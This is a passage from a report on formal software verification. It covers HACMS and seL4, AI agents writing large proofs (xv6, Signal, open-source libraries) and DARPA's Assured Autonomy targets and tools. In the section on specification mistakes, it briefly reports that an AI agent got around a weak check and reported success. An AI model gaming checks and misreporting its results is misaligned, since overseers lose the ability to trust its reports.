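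The drafters had accepted all three additions by the time of the 2026 summit, though the standard was not yet final. Without them, Andronick argues, the maker of a verified system would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the code for memory errors that a proof had already ruled out. Andronick has an obvious interest in the change, but it would still give manufacturers an incentive to verify their systems, since verification would save them some of the other work. She doesn't connect the additions with HACMS in her account.

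The organisers of a panel at the same summit described a circular problem. Regulators elsewhere won't require formal verification until its tools and services are mature, but companies won't pay to develop those tools until there is a market, which a requirement would create.

### Whether AI has made proofs cheaper

Fisher and colleagues named five obstacles in 2017. They had already seen the last one, wrong assumptions, in the bugs that testers found in CompCert. The other four concerned cost in one form or another:

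- **Expertise.** A 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods.
- **Effort.** One verified implementation of a standard cryptographic function had 407 lines of code and 14,400 lines of proof.
- **Performance.** Sending a message through seL4 took 227 processor cycles, compared with 206 for an unverified rival. Programs compiled with CompCert ran 12% slower than with a common compiler at its usual optimisation level.
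- **Time to market.** Facebook could check a code change in under 10 minutes with an automatic tool, but the tool proved only the absence of a few kinds of error.

They also advised engineers not to verify existing code. Writing a program and its proof together is easier, because the programmer can avoid constructions that are hard to reason about.

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems that write proofs changed much of this. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel, with AI agents writing the proofs. The kernel's 6,657 lines of code were not written with verification in mind. The work took 102 days, including developing a new framework for reasoning about the hardware.

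Their main theorem is that if a user types a command that prints "hello world", the computer can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. To prove this, the agents had to show that the kernel correctly handles interrupts, several processor cores and sudden power failures. The proof covers the compiled program, including the start-up code and direct memory access by the disk, both of which were gaps in the seL4 proofs during HACMS.

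Kaashoek and Zeldovich had earlier worked on FSCQ, a verified file system. According to Fisher and colleagues, FSCQ took just under five person-years and ran at 80% of the speed of xv6's own file system. The new project took the two a little over half a person-year, assuming they were the whole team and worked on it every day. In it they verified the xv6 file system and the rest of the kernel. Better tools explain part of the difference in effort, but greater skill is unlikely to explain much of it, because they were already experts when they worked on FSCQ.

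Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, estimates that the original seL4 proof took 23 lines and half a person-day of work for each line of code. The xv6 proof took about ten times as many lines, 240 for each line of code, but on the same assumptions only about 15 minutes of human work. The extra length hardly matters to people, because a small program checks every step and nobody has to read the proof.

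Other projects point the same way:

- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in their compiled form, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs come to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports.
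- Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report more than three million lines of proof about the core cryptography of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions.
- Jason Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, directed a small group of agents that produced a chain of verified software and a processor design in five weeks. He used ordinary consumer subscriptions.
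- The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, although people had already written the statements to prove.

These results largely overturn the advice against verifying existing code. They also weaken the objection that verified programs are slow. Such programs were often slow because every optimization needed more proof, and researchers stopped optimizing when the speed was good enough. If proofs take little effort to produce, engineers can keep the fast version and verify it.

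The need for expertise is harder to overcome. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the framework in detail and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. An engineer who doesn't know what a good specification looks like would struggle to give such instructions.

Mistakes in specifications also survive, however the proof is written. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents both wrote and verified. One encoder for quantum-resistant cryptography was correct for only one of its settings. A key-derivation routine had values in the wrong order but passed every proof because nobody had specified the order. The developers needed test data, trials with other people's software and human review to catch such defects. In another case, an agent got around a weak check and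 reported success.

HACMS had the same trouble with its geofence and its model of a ground vehicle's brakes. Writing proofs faster would not have helped the engineers find out how hard the vehicle could brake. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's proof depended on the official model of the RISC-V processor, and they found an error in that model.

The xv6 theorem also guarantees less than a vehicle needs. The researchers acknowledge that a kernel that printed nothing would satisfy it, so it couldn't guarantee that a drone obeys a command to land. It also doesn't show that one program's secrets are safe from another. The argument for encryption on the Little Bird required that the camera software could not read the key, and seL4 is still the better basis for that.

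None of these projects involved a vehicle. INSPECTA comes closest, since its teams are building agents that write the models, contracts, code and tests for a HAMR system, while a person reviews the design and the properties at set points. Hatcliff reports experiments on example systems. Galois and DornerWorks have verified a network driver for a deployed system by more conventional means, using a tool that matured under PROVERS. They had little time and money, so they worked on the existing C code and replaced its kernel calls with minimal specifications.

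Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of Kry10, thinks the remaining obstacles are mostly the field's own fault. He blames a history of exaggerated promises, tools that are unpleasant to use, and researchers who stay in the laboratory when customers need support. His company sells an seL4 product, so he would benefit if customers believed the technical problems were solved. But his complaint fits what the Red Team found in HACMS, where users expected guarantees the tools did not provide.

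### Assured Autonomy and its targets

When Neema presented Assured Autonomy in 2017, he gave numerical targets for each phase. He labelled them as illustrations and asked bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods. The targets were therefore not commitments, but they show what DARPA thought was worth aiming for.

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State dimensions a proof can handle | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
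| Learned components in the system | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing overhead of monitors | no figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence | no figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

Each added state dimension makes a proof much harder. State dimensions are the numbers that describe a system at one moment, such as its position, speed and heading. If a tool divided every dimension into ten intervals and checked each combination, 20 dimensions would give 10²⁰ cases and 100 would give 10¹⁰⁰. Practical tools avoid checking cases one by one, but systems with many dimensions are still difficult for them to handle.

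The Vanderbilt team's proofs of underwater obstacle avoidance covered one neural controller and a motion model with eight state variables, fewer than the Phase 1 target for dimensions. No public result from the program comes near 100 dimensions with four to six learned components.

**Monitoring overhead.** The published overhead figures are for single monitors, while the target was a share of the whole system's computing resources. The faster of Cai and Koutsoukos's two detectors of unfamiliar images used about 4% of the time between images, while the slower one couldn't keep up. An overhead of 10% was therefore realistic for at least one kind of monitor, but no public measurement exists for a full set of monitors on one of the program's vehicles.

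**Conditional evidence.** The Vanderbilt assurance case for a pipe-following vehicle had about 100 elements. That count includes claims and other parts of the argument as well as evidence, so it can't be compared with the target of 1,000 pieces of evidence. Nobody has published a demonstration in which a vehicle re-evaluated that many as it moved.

**Physical trials.** Cutting 10,000 to 100,000 trials by a factor of 1,000 would leave 10 to 100, too few to establish a low failure rate on their own. If a vehicle completes 100 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level. The upper limit would be 26% after 10 trials without a failure, and 0.03% after 10,000. Proofs, simulations and monitors would have to supply the rest of the confidence, and someone would have to show that they justify it. DARPA has published no figure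 for how far the program reduced the number of trials.

### The tools, the competition and aviation

*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the program's own summary of its results, lists a toolbox, workshops on AI safety, a competition for verifying neural networks, publications and international collaborations, but no product or military system in service. The team released the toolbox through a website for researchers and planned a second release through the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In May 2022, DOT&E wrote that DARPA expected engineers to be able to use the tools in commercial and defence design software.

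DARPA's *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal* was still online in early 2026. It describes the program as work in progress, although the program was planned to end in April 2022. The portal is a useful archive of videos, papers and tool descriptions, but no public source documents anyone outside the program using the tools to approve a vehicle.

Taylor Johnson, who led Vanderbilt's verification work, co-founded the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which held its seventh edition in 2026 and included a taxiing benchmark. Entrants run their tools on the same networks and properties, so researchers can see which tool proves the most in a given time. The portal also hosts the *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* on a related 2019 contest, in which the tools had to analyse a neural controller together with the system it controls.

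DARPA deserves some credit for this, since the briefing charts list a verification competition among the program's outputs. But Johnson's research has had many other sponsors, including the National Science Foundation and several companies. The contests also measure progress on small, well-defined problems, so a tool can win without helping anyone specify what a camera network must guarantee on a wet runway.

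In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) looked at how such methods fit into the usual stages of building, buying and maintaining a military system. Wigness worked at the Army Research Laboratory, part of the kind of organisation the program hoped to help. The three researchers credit Assured Autonomy with advancing both formal methods and run-time monitoring, but warn that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out where the methods belong in the engineering process. They also note that no framework existed for comparing how thorough or effective the techniques are, so a buyer would have had trouble choosing between them.

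The program had its best chance of influencing official rules in aviation. Darren Cofer, who led the Collins team, belongs to SAE committee G-34, which is writing guidance on certifying machine learning aboard aircraft. He could bring the lessons of the taxiing and collision-avoidance work to the committee. He had earlier helped write the supplement that lets developers use formal methods as evidence for conventional flight software.

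His membership doesn't show that he did, or that the committee accepted them. The run-time assurance standard ASTM F3269 isn't evidence of influence either, because its first version appeared before the program's research began. There is also no public evidence that a regulator based its machine-learning guidance on results from Assured Autonomy.
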